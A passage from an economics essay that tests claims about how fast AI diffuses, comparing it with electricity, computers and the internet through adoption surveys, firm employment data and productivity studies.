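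Esposito and Zhang conclude that the time from breakthrough to product fell from 14 years for electricity to six for both computing and AI, while the time from product to standard stayed at about four years. The first result depends heavily on which dates are chosen. Pearl Street sold light to paying customers, so it could equally count as the first usable product, three years after the lamp. GPT-2 was a research model that few people outside the field used. The table shows the results with other defensible dates.

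| Technology | Breakthrough | First usable product | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (Esposito and Zhang) | Pearl Street, 1882 | Niagara line, 1896 | 14 |
| Electricity | Edison's lamp, 1879 | Pearl Street, 1882 | 3 |
| Electricity | Practical dynamo, 1867 | Pearl Street, 1882 | 15 |
| Computing (Esposito and Zhang) | Microprocessor, 1971 | Personal computers, 1977 | 6 |
| Computing | ENIAC, 1945 | An insurer's UNIVAC, 1954 | 9 |
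| Computing | ENIAC, 1945 | Personal computers, 1977 | 32 |
| AI (Esposito and Zhang) | AlexNet, 2012 | GPT-2, 2019 | 6 |
| AI | AlexNet, 2012 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 10 |
| AI | Transformer design, 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 |

The transformer is the design behind today's language models. Depending on which rows one picks, AI took either longer than electricity to reach a usable product or a third as long, so the table is not evidence that this delay has been shrinking. David and Wright's warning that matching numbers from two episodes may be a coincidence also applies here.

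The comparison of use at work holds up better. In Census Bureau surveys, 25 percent of employed adults used a computer at work in 1984, seven years after the first mass-market personal computers, and 46 percent did in 1993, after sixteen years. For the internet, the share was 42 percent in 2001, six years after it opened to commerce. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who run a regular survey of generative AI, found that 33 percent of employed adults used it for their jobs in mid-2024 and 45 percent did in the second quarter of 2026, seven years after GPT-2 and three and a half after ChatGPT. Counting from the IBM PC would cut the computer's sixteen years to twelve, but its spread would still be much slower. On any reasonable choice of dates, generative AI spread among workers at least about as fast as the internet and faster than the computer.

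The growth rate of the odds of use provides a check that needs no starting date, because it is constant on a logistic curve. The rates below are calculated from the surveys that Esposito and Zhang cite and, for motors, from the census figures on factory power.

| Technology | Period | Share using it | Growth in the odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, share of factory drive | 1899–1919 | 5 to 50% | 16% |
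| Computers, employed adults | 1984–93 | 25 to 46% | 11% |
| Internet at work, employed adults | 1997–2001 | 16 to 42% | 40% |
| Generative AI at work, employed adults | 2024–26 | 33 to 45% | 29% |
| AI in producing goods or services, US firms | 2023–25 | 3.7 to 10% | 66% |

The figure for firms probably overstates how fast adoption will grow in the long run. The odds of adoption for electric motors also grew about twice as fast in the 1890s as over the next twenty years. Only 42 percent of workers used the internet at work as late as 2003, so adoption can rise quickly and still stop well before it reaches everyone.

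### New firms and the timing of jobs

Esposito and Zhang's larger argument is that a new technology cuts jobs in existing firms before new firms replace them, so early payroll figures give too gloomy a picture. They cite Census data on the computing era. Firms that first hired staff in 1978 or later employed 45.7 million people by 1998, or 42.4 percent of everyone on a payroll. Firms that existed before 1978 employed 5.7 million fewer people in 1998 than in 1978. The new firms' jobs also lasted reasonably well, as each year's entrants together kept about 80 percent of their initial employment after five years.

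The 42.4 percent figure is weaker evidence about computers than it seems. It includes every restaurant, clinic and building contractor that opened in those twenty years. The older group cannot gain members, so its share would shrink in any period. We would need the same figure for a period before computers spread to attribute the change to them, and the Census series starts too late for that.

Esposito and Zhang measured how exposed each industry was to automation, using patents from the 1980s and the occupations it employed in 1980. By 1982, industries one standard deviation more exposed than average had lost about an extra 5 percent of their 1978 employment in existing firms. The standard error was 1.8 points, so these early losses are fairly well established. By 1998, new firms in those industries had added about 6 points more, but the standard error was over 7, so the later gains are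 only a possibility.

If AI repeats this pattern, the first sign will be fewer jobs in exposed occupations at existing firms. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reported in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 16 percent in the most exposed occupations, relative to others. However, Esposito and Zhang found no significant link between exposure and job losses in the Labor Department's data for whole industries up to the first quarter of 2026.

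Esposito and Zhang interpret the payroll data with a model in which a sudden 50 percent gain in the efficiency of AI computing immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent if existing businesses need time to expand. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours never fall by more than about a quarter of a percent. The payroll data rule out the sudden version, at least for a shock of that size, but they acknowledge that the data cannot distinguish the gradual version from no effect at all.

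### Wide use and small measured gains

Business adoption is lower than use by workers, and estimates of it vary with who answers and what the question is. The Census Bureau found 3.7 percent of firms with employees using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and 10 percent in October 2025. In November 2025 it began asking about AI in any part of the business. The share was then 17 percent, and it reached 24 percent by October 2026, so part of the jump since 2025 comes from the new question. McKinsey, a consulting firm, reported 88 percent in November 2025. Baily and colleagues point out that most of the Census Bureau's firms are small, while McKinsey's respondents come heavily from large corporations. Both figures can be right, and a forecaster could use either.

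People who use AI at work often use it little. Gallup found that half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 percent used it daily. Narayanan notes that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. He derives a gain in labor productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that AI made those hours about a quarter more productive. Even the largest gain in that range would be a one-time rise, and it would be hard to see in national figures if it were spread over several years.

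Evidence on output tends to support the gradual account. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026. Writing code was evidently not the main constraint on releases, because someone still has to decide what to build, test it and find customers. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this kind of speed limit at the innovation stage. Still, 30 percent more releases is not a small effect. Electricity raised output per worker in the North Carolina cotton mills by about 10 percent, although software releases are a much looser measure of output than pounds of yarn.

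*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran et al., 2025) uses Census data for 2017 and 2021 to study AI in American manufacturing. Plants that adopted AI at first became less productive and less profitable, and the losses were concentrated in older businesses. Among firms that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster over time, but this comparison leaves out firms that failed after adopting it. The pattern looks like the J-curve at the level of the plant. The dip seems to be partly real and not only a gap in the accounts, since part of the loss came from older plants abandoning their established management routines. The study mostly covers older kinds of AI, such as machine vision on a production line, which had to fit into physical plant.

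Early results for programmers were mixed too. In a 2025 trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, the research group METR found that experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is poor evidence about the systems of late 2026, but it is a better reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

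So far AI has spread quickly among workers and less quickly among firms, with little visible effect on output or payrolls. Advocates of the gradual reading expected this, but opponents can reply that their argument is about systems that can handle their own installation, which firms have hardly begun to use. Sarma and colleagues doubt that present adoption figures can settle the matter, and suggest that settling it may require seeing far more capable systems face the same obstacles.

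### A dispute about history

Fisher and Severini claim that the argument over whether AI is a normal technology is more about views of history than about the technology itself. This explains much of the disagreement. People on both sides accept that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months and that factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity. They disagree about whether factories took that long because of something lasting about how organizations change or because of conditions at the time, such as expensive power and the lack of a grid.

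The claim applies best to diffusion. It applies less well to research, because whether AI can take over most of the work of improving AI is a question about the technology, and the history of steam, electricity and computing contains no case of a technology doing this. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that self-improving AI would make them more likely to be wrong, so part of the dispute would remain even if both sides agreed about the past.
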